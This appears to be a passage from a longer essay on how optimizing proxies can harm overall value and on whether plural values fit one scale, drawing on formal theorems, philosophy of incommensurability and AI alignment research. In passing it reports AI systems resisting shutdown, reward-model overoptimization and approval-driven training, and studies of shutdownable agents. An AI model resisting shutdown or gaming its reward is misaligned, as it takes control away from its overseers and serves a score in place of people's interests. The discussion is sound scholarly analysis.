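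The other assumption is that someone pursues the proxy as far as possible. Training a chatbot against a fixed reward model can come close to that. The deans who sought a higher rank did not go that far, because most still had other aims, and a hospital that has met a pass mark has little reason to raise its score further.

A second theorem, about how bad things can get, assumes a condition called compactness. This means that for any level of overall value, the states that reach that level within the resource limit form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a change that goes far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable. The condition tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute adds less value or takes more resources.

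Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the following result holds if and only if a compactness condition is met. For any proxy that omits some attribute, and any level of overall value, however low, completely optimizing the proxy will bring overall value down to that level or below, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The proof that compactness is sufficient resembles the earlier one. Compactness guarantees that among the attainable states worth at least, for example, 5, there is one with the highest proxy score. Starting from that state, lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resource to raise a counted one increases the score further. So the state with the highest score overall must be worth less than 5. The same argument works for any other number, as long as the omitted attribute can still be lowered.

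Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe their recommender as an example of this theorem, but it shows only that a proxy can do harm, not that the harm is unlimited. The recommender's overall value never falls below about 14.1, because diversity stops at zero. Reducing diversity further would use up attention instead of freeing it, since the square of a negative number is positive.

### Neth's balance conditions

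The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness does not explain when proxies fail. He imagines a world with only two valuable attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Overall value is x + y, neither attribute can fall below 0, and the limit is:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best attainable state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and people maximize happiness alone, they end with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Overall value falls from 6 to 4.25 if they started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if they started with 2 of each. The proxy, the limit and the final state are the same in both cases, so whether the proxy does harm depends on the starting point. With 2 of each, people were using less than half of the available resource and had more to gain. English hospitals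 where patients had waited over a year may have been in a similar position.

Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. It only shows that the result would be terrible if beauty could fall far enough. If its minimum were −10, for example, overall value would end at about −5.7.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any measure of value that has a lowest possible level. If every total in his example were rescaled to between 0 and 1 without changing the order, compactness would no longer hold, but maximizing happiness would still take people from 3 of each to a worse state.

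He proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every attainable state where overall value is highest, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance.** At least one omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every attainable state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present.

Maximizing the proxy misses the best result if Minimal Balance holds, and eventually leaves people worse off than when they started if Actual Balance holds. Both starting points in the example satisfy Minimal Balance. Only the start with 3 of each satisfies Actual Balance, because it is worth more (6) than the best state without any beauty (4.25), while the other start is worth less (4).

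Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the first theorem already shows that omitted attributes end at their minimum. But people can often judge whether it holds without a complete formula for value, by asking whether losing all of an omitted attribute would be worse than the present, whatever they gained elsewhere. For example, losing all follow-up care at an eye clinic would surely be worse than the present, whatever else improved. People also need only rank the relevant states as better or worse, without saying by how much.

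Neth's results describe only the end of the process. They don't show how soon the harm begins or whether a proxy does good for years beforehand.

Where people can put numbers on overall value, Neth suggests calculating two losses, one compared with the best state and one compared with the start. In his example, maximizing happiness leaves people 2.4 units of value short of the best state. Measuring beauty and pursuing both is worth doing if it would use up less value than that. Compared with the start, people who had 3 units each of happiness and beauty lose 1.75, while those who had 2 of each gain 0.25.

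### Including every value with the wrong trade-offs

Adding the missing attribute may not be enough if it gets too little weight. Suppose people in Neth's example include beauty but give happiness ten times as much weight, so they maximize 10x + y. They end with a happiness of 4.18 and a beauty of 0.86, for a total value of 5.05. If they started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, they are still worse off. If happiness has at least 19 times the weight of beauty, the result is the same as leaving beauty out.

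Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They consider proxies that increase with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off differently than people do. Optimizing such a proxy leads to the Pareto frontier, where raising one attribute means lowering another, but it may lead to any point on the frontier, including the one people value least.

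In one example, an AI system manages a restaurant where both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction matter. One possible proxy rises with both, but is highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and nobody enjoys them. Owners who wanted a compromise would get a bad result even though the system had accurate data on everything they valued.

Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist whenever the frontier contains a bad enough point, but they don't estimate how likely anyone is to choose one. The Human Development Index includes longevity but can rise while lives get shorter, because it gives a year of life so little weight in poor countries. OpenAI describes a similar case in GPT-4o, whose training kept the original reward signal but let users' approval outweigh it.

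A proxy can also match people's judgements of most outcomes and be wrong about the one it ranks highest. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. The system's values match its designers' for three settings, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. A test of settings chosen at random would find its values correct 75% of the time, but if the system always picked the setting with the highest value, it would cause a collision every time.

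### Outcomes that a weighted sum cannot reach

Sometimes no weights lead to the outcome people want, as with the chatbot answer that scored 4 for both helpfulness and safety. Suppose the town library has one reading room, and children's events disturb people studying. In a week, the room can provide 100 good hours of study, 100 good hours of events or, if both share it every day, 40 good hours of each.

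If the two activities' weights add up to 1, sharing always scores 40, while using the room only for the activity with the larger weight scores at least 50. A council that prefers sharing therefore cannot give it the highest score by adjusting the weights.

This happens because the frontier curves inwards. A straight line between the two extremes passes through 50 hours of each, and sharing falls below that line. Any point on the line scores an average of the two extremes, so it can't score higher than both, and a point below the line scores lower still.

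In the recommender and in Neth's world, the frontier curves outwards, and each point on it results from some set of weights. If the frontier is straight, as it is for a builder who can move hours freely between speed and care, almost any weights lead to one extreme or the other.

The council has other ways to reach a compromise. If it multiplies the hours, as UNDP multiplies the parts of the Human Development Index, sharing scores 1,600 and each extreme scores 0. It could also require at least 30 hours of each activity and then use a weighted sum to choose among the remaining options. Alternating days might be better than either, because it would provide about 50 hours of each activity. But alternation isn't always possible, for example when a hospital has one donated lung and two patients who need it.

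### What each remedy requires people to measure

One way to prevent harm is to keep everything the proxy omits at its present level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in the proxy is then a gain in overall value, as long as the proxy values the counted attributes correctly. In Neth's example, people who start with happiness and beauty both at 3 can keep beauty at 3 and raise happiness to 3.58, for a total of 6.58, which is almost the best possible. But they have to measure beauty to know that it has stayed the same.

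An institution can often protect resources instead of results. The library could reserve floor space for study and set a fixed conservation budget, then let its staff increase lending as much as they like. It would need only a floor plan and its accounts to check that the space and budget were protected, but it wouldn't learn from them whether the photographs were decaying.

Another remedy is to keep revising the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained from a small increase in that attribute, divided by the resources the increase would use. When happiness is 4 and beauty is 1 in Neth's example, beauty is eight times as sensitive, so people should move resources towards it. If the proxy always includes the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine does not change the others, the process ends at the best attainable state. The proof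 also assumes compactness and that resources do not become more productive as people put more into one attribute.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute at some point, and to know how much each one matters. If they could do that, they might not need a proxy. Revision can still help when people measure only some of the attributes. About six months after the new score began, OPTN gave more points to lung patients with blood type O because it could see in the data that their transplant rates had fallen. It could not have corrected a harm to a group that nobody recorded. Revision also has to come before the damage is permanent.

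Using several proxies protects against mistakes in any one of them, but Neth points out that they can all miss the same thing. A library that counts loans, downloads and reading-group members measures reading in three ways but doesn't measure the shelter it provides. Several proxies can solve the problem only if each thing people value affects at least one of them.

Stopping early requires less knowledge, because people need to know only whether overall value is rising or falling, and can stop when it falls. They can't learn this from the proxy, which can keep rising after overall value starts to fall. In the recommender example, the best time to stop is when the proxy reaches 10, but the proxy continues to rise to 14.1. In the reward-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, a separate judge was needed to detect that answers were getting worse.

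Neth adds that harm may appear late or have another cause, such as a natural disaster. People may also be unable to stop. He mentions evidence that some AI systems resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Institutions can be slow to act for more ordinary reasons. In 2007, Wara described the excessive payments for HFC-23 credits, but the European Union did not ban the credits from its market until 2013.

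People can also avoid always taking the highest-scoring option. Cross and colleagues recommend considering quantilizers, a design that the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the available options by the proxy and picks one at random from the top portion, such as the top tenth. Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary options would be disastrous. Even if all of them are in the top tenth, the chance of picking one is 1 in 1,000. A system that always takes the highest-scoring option might pick a disastrous one every time.

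This method works without measuring what the proxy omits, but it requires a set of options in which disasters are known to be rare. It also gives up some of the proxy's benefits and offers little protection against common harms. If nearly every plan for raising a law school's rank takes scholarships away from students who need them, a plan chosen at random from the best tenth will probably do so too.

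## Whether plural values fit on one scale, and how to choose if they do not

Most models of proxies assume that, of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. If that is false for some outcomes, no weights can rank them correctly, however well an institution measures and consults. A well-known argument against the assumption starts from a choice of career.

### The small-improvement argument

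The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses his example to introduce what Ruth Chang calls the small-improvement argument. With an invented pay rise, it goes like this:

1. For this person, the legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The same legal career with £1,000 more a year is better than the legal career without it.
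3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other, so the better-paid legal career would beat music. It doesn't, so the original careers are not equally good.

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, and the last step follows logically. The first and third premises rest on judgement, but many people find them convincing when they think about a hard choice of their own. In a real tie, such as between two £10 notes, adding a penny to one side makes it the better choice.

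The same may be true of a restored newspaper and 50 library loans. If neither is better, and 51 loans are still not better than the newspaper, then the newspaper is not worth exactly 50 loans.

### Four readings of the argument

Philosophers disagree about what the argument shows:

| Reading | Is "law is better" true? | What could settle the choice |
|---|---|---|
| The careers are incomparable | No, and nor is "music is better" or "they are equal" | Nothing about how good they are |
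| They are on a par | No, but a fourth relation holds between them | Committing to one of them |
| "Better" is vague | Neither true nor false | Making "better" more precise |
| Nobody knows which is better | Perhaps, but nobody can tell | More knowledge, if anyone can get it |

Raz held that such careers are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies that this follows only if two things can compare in no way other than better, worse or equal. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would call every tie incomparable because they had overlooked equality. Chang argues that Raz similarly overlooks a fourth relation, parity.

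To show that options on a par are comparable, Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to someone so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative. Mozart is therefore comparable with the worst sculptor. Chang argues that a tiny difference between neighbours can't make comparison impossible, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. If "comparable" is vague in the same way, many tiny steps could lead from comparable to incomparable.

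Broome's *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* explains hard choices by vagueness in the word "better". His example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who had to choose between looking after his mother and leaving to join the Free French Forces in Britain. Broome considers many versions of leaving, from almost hopeless to almost sure to succeed. Staying is definitely better than the least promising versions and definitely worse than the most promising. For those in between, leaving is better on some ways of making "better" precise and worse on others. As the student's chances improve, leaving is better on more of them, which fits the feeling that it is gradually becoming the stronger option. On Raz's or Chang's view, leaving is not better anywhere within a middle range of versions, and improving the student's chances within that range seems to change nothing.

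Broome once had a more formal argument, but he now accepts that Elson has found an exception to its main principle. He calls his remaining formal evidence inconclusive.

On the last reading, either one career is better or the two are exactly equal, but the person cannot tell which. A rise of £1,000 doesn't settle her choice only because her estimate of how the careers compare could be off by more than £1,000. Nicolas Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness, and it seems unable to rule out ignorance either.

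Which reading is right matters somewhat to a council setting weights. If "better" is vague, any weight within the vague range is as defensible as another. If the council lacks knowledge, one weight is correct, but the council will probably not choose it. On every reading, though, a well-informed and thoughtful councillor may be unable to give an exact trade-off rate.

### The case for one scale

People who say they can't compare two goods still choose between them. Parents give up time with their children for higher pay, and councils close libraries to repair roads. From such choices, an economist can work out the rate at which people trade one good for another. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if maximizing the average of a single number, which economists call utility. One condition, completeness, requires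 that for any two options the person prefers one or is indifferent. The small-improvement argument challenges this condition.

Refusing to set a rate can also be wasteful. Suppose a town has two branch libraries. The northern branch gives up four hours of quiet study for each extra shelter visit, and the southern branch gives up one. If the northern branch takes one visit fewer and the southern branch one more, the town gains three hours of study and provides as much shelter as before. The town can keep gaining this way until both branches trade study for shelter at the same rate.

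Incomplete preferences also seem to leave people open to exploitation. Suppose the person in Raz's example has been offered the better-paid legal job. An agent offers to swap it for a place in an orchestra, and she agrees because she prefers neither. The agent then offers her the original legal job for the orchestra place, and she agrees again. She is now £1,000 a year worse off, although neither swap went against her preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, credit Johan Gustafsson with the most extensive version of this argument. He defends completeness first and then uses it to defend the other three conditions.

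Caspar Hare found a further puzzle involving chance. She must choose between two gambles on one coin toss. The first gives her the better-paid legal job on heads and a slightly better orchestra place on tails. The second gives her the ordinary orchestra place on heads and the ordinary legal job on tails. The first seems clearly better, because it offers the same chance of each career with a bonus added. Yet however the coin lands, she can't say that the first gamble has given her a better career than the second would have. Hare thinks she should choose the first, and someone who ranks everything on one scale easily reaches the same answer.

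### Choices without a prior scale

A choice does not necessarily reveal a trade-off rate between values that existed beforehand. Wang points out that a traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, may have found the cities incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and formed a preference by thinking about it. An observer sees the same choice in each case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people first evaluate options by separate standards, then combine those evaluations as far as they can, and then decide. On that account, people may create the trade-off rate while choosing. The rate may also differ next time, and some pairs of options may remain unranked.

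The branch libraries show that a town should trade study for shelter at the same rate in every branch, but not that any particular rate is correct, because the three extra hours are a gain whatever study and shelter are worth.

The exploitation argument depends on how people respond to a series of offers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe Elliott Thornley's reply that people can refuse any option they prefer less than one they have already turned down. The person in the example gave up the better-paid legal job, so she refuses the ordinary legal job and loses nothing. Sami Petersen's rule formalizes this idea and protects people with incomplete preferences from such schemes.

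A drawback of this protection is that two people with the same values and offers may have to choose differently if they turned down different things in the past. Gustafsson assumes that only the options still ahead should matter. An institution would have to record what it rejected, and new officials would have to respect decisions they didn't make. That seems workable, since courts and planning committees already refer to earlier decisions. The exploitation argument therefore gives people with incomplete preferences a reason to remember their past choices, but it does not force them to rank everything.

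### Anderson on ways of valuing

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argued that people properly value different goods in different ways. For example, they respect strangers, love their friends and use their tools. Even if there were a rate for converting one value into another, a scale could show how much someone values each of these, but not how. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains that if one unit measured the value of both a child and a beach holiday, a parent's attitudes to losing them should differ only in degree.

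Anderson also argues that comparing the overall value of two goods makes sense only if the comparison serves a practical purpose. She thinks ranking every work of art would be pointless, and that people with a free Sunday may reasonably follow a whim instead of comparing their options. She imagines a woman who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. In ordinary moral thinking, Anderson says, the woman would consider what she owes her mother and her friend rather than calculate which of them is worth more.

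Chang answers that people sometimes have to make the comparisons Anderson considers pointless. A museum that can afford only one of two paintings, for example, needs some way to choose. Chang adds that two goods can be comparable without having any valuable property in common.

Raz gives a related example in which someone offers a person a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks that having such a relationship requires refusing to treat companionship and money as comparable. Chang replies that people refuse the trade in only one direction. They won't sell a friendship, but they would gladly buy one if they could. If money and friendship were incomparable, neither would rank above the other, so she concludes that in such cases friendship ranks emphatically above money.

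Her reply is convincing about friendship and money, but much of Anderson's point still stands. Someone can rank a friend above any sum and still think a price misrepresents what a friend is. Asking what people owe each other, as Anderson does, is an alternative to adding up values, but it may not give an answer either when two duties conflict.

### Trade-offs that people refuse to consider

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied this kind of indignation in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). They asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between spending $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy and spending it on other hospital needs. In another version, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. The researchers varied what he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

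When a hospital administrator had to choose which of two boys to save, people thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time. When he had to choose between saving a boy and saving the hospital $1 million, they thought worse of him for deliberating, even if he then saved the boy. Tetlock calls trading a sacred value, such as a life, for money a taboo trade-off. *Thinking the Unthinkable* (2003) reports that people who object to such trades often accept them once someone presents them as a tragic choice between two sacred values. For instance, the $1 million might pay for equipment that saves other patients.

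This refusal is weak evidence that lives and money are incomparable, because people who condemn the administrator for choosing the money are making a very definite comparison between the two. They also stop refusing when the description changes, which suggests that they are partly reacting to what his deliberation seems to reveal about him.

But attitudes can be part of what people value. The experiment fits Raz's idea that being willing to weigh some things against money shows a lack of commitment to them. A patient may reasonably want a doctor who would never weigh her life against money, even though someone has to divide the hospital's limited budget. One response is to let a separate body set the budget, so that the doctor doesn't have to consider the price of each life.

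### Arrow's theorem and ranking by criteria

Someone who can't measure values in a common unit might try to use only rankings. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining voters' rankings. His proof does not depend on the rankings coming from people, so it applies equally to criteria. The mathematician Kenneth May gave an example in 1954. He asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time:

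| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | Y | Z |
| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Third | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on two of the three criteria, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. A student who always chose the partner who was ahead on more criteria would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, and 17 of the 62 students did.

Arrow showed that the difficulty is general. When there are at least three options, no method that uses only rankings can meet all these conditions:

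- It gives a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the separate rankings are.
- If every criterion places one option above another, so does the method.
- The order of two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always decides.

Counting criteria breaks the first condition. Borda count breaks the third, which is why a bad chatbot answer could change the order of two better ones. Giving one criterion strict priority breaks the fourth, though this matters less than in an election. It would be unfair for one voter to decide everything, but an airline may be right to let safety outrank legroom.

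Extra information can solve this problem, but the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring each criterion on its own scale is not enough if nothing connects the scales. If the library recorded study in minutes instead of hours, study would count for 60 times as much in a simple sum. To use a weighted sum, people have to know how a unit on one scale compares with a unit on another. They could instead judge each option by the criterion on which it does worst, but then they would have to know whether a given level of quiet is worse than a given level of shelter.

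Multiplying measures requires less information than adding them. If every measure is positive and has a true zero, changing a measure's unit multiplies every option's score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. People still have to choose how strongly each measure affects the product, as UNDP did when it treated the three parts of the Human Development Index equally. Arrow's theorem shows that rankings alone are not enough, and most ways around it require comparisons that a pluralist may doubt anyone can make.

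### Choosing without a common scale

An institution can begin by discarding dominated options, those off the Pareto frontier. This requires no weights, but it eliminates few options when there are many values. If 100 options are ranked at random on each value, an average of about 5 remain with two values, 14 with three and 44 with five. Some of the remaining options may be absurd, such as flying every liver across the country to prevent one death. Sen would allow people to choose any option that is not worse overall than another. This rule excludes the absurd options, but someone who follows only this rule could still accept both of the agent's career swaps.

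Minimum thresholds eliminate options that do very badly on any value. The philosopher Michael Slote defends choosing what is good enough even when something better is available. Setting thresholds requires a judgement about each value separately, but no exchange rate between values. However, an option that falls just short counts as a complete failure, and the rule gives no credit for exceeding the minimum. If no option passes, someone has to decide which threshold to lower, which requires the kind of comparison between values that the rule was meant to avoid.

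Strict priorities rank values, so a lower value matters only when options tie on every higher one. Chang illustrates this with the idea that no amount of chocolate could outweigh the use of even a little finger. She also shows how demanding such a rule can be. An emergency doctor who works 16 hours a day could save more lives by working 20, so if life always came before pleasure, the doctor could never stop for a good meal. Precise measurement makes ties rare, so lower values seldom count. If life ranked first, a plan that saves 10.01 lives on average would beat one that saves 10, however badly it did on every other value. Giving a value priority only up to a certain level avoids these extreme cases, but someone then has to choose the level.

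Publishing separate measures, as in the UN group's dashboard, leaves the overall judgment to readers. Applicants with different aims could use the same figures from a law school, but nobody else could examine the weights each applicant used. The school could also advertise whichever figure looks best.

Deliberation can make the values more specific, which sometimes removes the conflict. The town council might find that shelter matters most on freezing days and quiet study mainly before the summer exams, and set aside the reading room accordingly. If two plans remain on a par, Chang thinks a person can commit to one and so create a reason to keep to it. Such a commitment would also stop the person in Raz's example from drifting between careers. But deliberation takes time and favours people who speak well. Two committees may treat similar cases differently, and without a formula an outsider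 will find it hard to show that either was biased. Written reasons help, because the next committee can be asked to follow them or explain why not.

### Can an AI system recognise a hard choice?

Wang argues that current AI agents can't recognise hard choices because their designers build them to optimise. A weighted sum gives each option a number, so one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. An agent can instead list the options on the Pareto frontier, but the list doesn't show which are equally good, which are hard to choose between and which are obviously worse. An agent that gives two options the same probability may be uncertain or indifferent, so equal probabilities aren't a reliable sign of a hard choice either.

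Wang argues that a chatbot isn't really choosing when it writes that a choice is hard, because it is predicting text and has no objectives of its own at stake. He adds that even if researchers treat it as a decision-maker, no study has shown that it can tell incommensurable options from equal ones. The lack of such a study doesn't prove that chatbots lack the ability.

His proposed remedy is an ensemble, a group of scoring models with slightly different weights. The agent prefers an option only if all the models do. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 4 for architecture, while Barcelona scores 4 and 8. One model gives cost 40% of the weight and the other gives it 60%:

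| | Cost counts for 40% | Cost counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Lisbon | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Lisbon, slightly cheaper (8.5 for cost) | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Lisbon, much cheaper (11 for cost) | 6.8 | 8.2 |

The two models rank the cities differently, and they still do when Lisbon becomes slightly cheaper. If the cities had been equally good, that small improvement would have made Lisbon the better choice. When Lisbon becomes much cheaper, both models rank it first.

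Wang has not tested the ensemble, and someone would have to decide that 40% to 60% is the right range. The calculation would also fit Broome's view, in which each set of weights is one way of making "better" precise, or the view of a designer who believes one weight is correct but doesn't know which. The ensemble could therefore flag a choice as hard without showing why.

A system that recognises a hard choice still needs a way to resolve it. Wang thinks that people can do this by reconsidering their priorities until they form a preference, and that no known AI system can do it as independently. Building such a system might be unwise, because if it can revise its own objectives, it could adopt ones its users would reject. The alternatives are to ask a person, which is too slow for a self-driving car in traffic, or to pick at random, which may be fine for choosing a holiday but not for decisions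 about a lung transplant.

Thornley and colleagues tested a simpler kind of incompleteness in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). To produce agents that would not resist being switched off, they trained agents in small grid worlds to pursue their goals well but choose at random between longer and shorter runs. The training worked in these settings, but choosing at random does not show that an agent recognises two options as incommensurable.

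### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems and institutions should record more about values than a ranking contains. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Written principles give more detail, but developers usually leave a language model to interpret them and work out how they fit together. The paper proposes "thick" models, which would represent what a person cares about, why it matters to her and how it relates to her other values. Such a model might record that she values honesty because it makes trust possible. A recommender system could use one to distinguish a wish for friendship from a habit of scrolling.

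In their own comparison of the approaches, they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, but one part of the idea has been tried. In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman used a chatbot to interview 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to difficult questions, including one about abortion. The chatbot asked what people would pay attention to in each situation, and participants then judged which of the resulting values were wiser. About 89% felt the process represented them well. This is encouraging evidence that people will take part in such a process, but it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on the results would behave.

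Thick models also require someone to decide what counts as a value and what counts as an addiction or a passing fashion. Edelman and colleagues want to leave people free to choose their own values, but a man who spends six hours a day on a game may disagree with the designers about whether he values it. A better description of two values also doesn't provide a rate for trading one against the other. The librarian could use it to understand why one visitor needs silence and another needs company, and to find room for both, but she would still have to choose between them if only one room were free.
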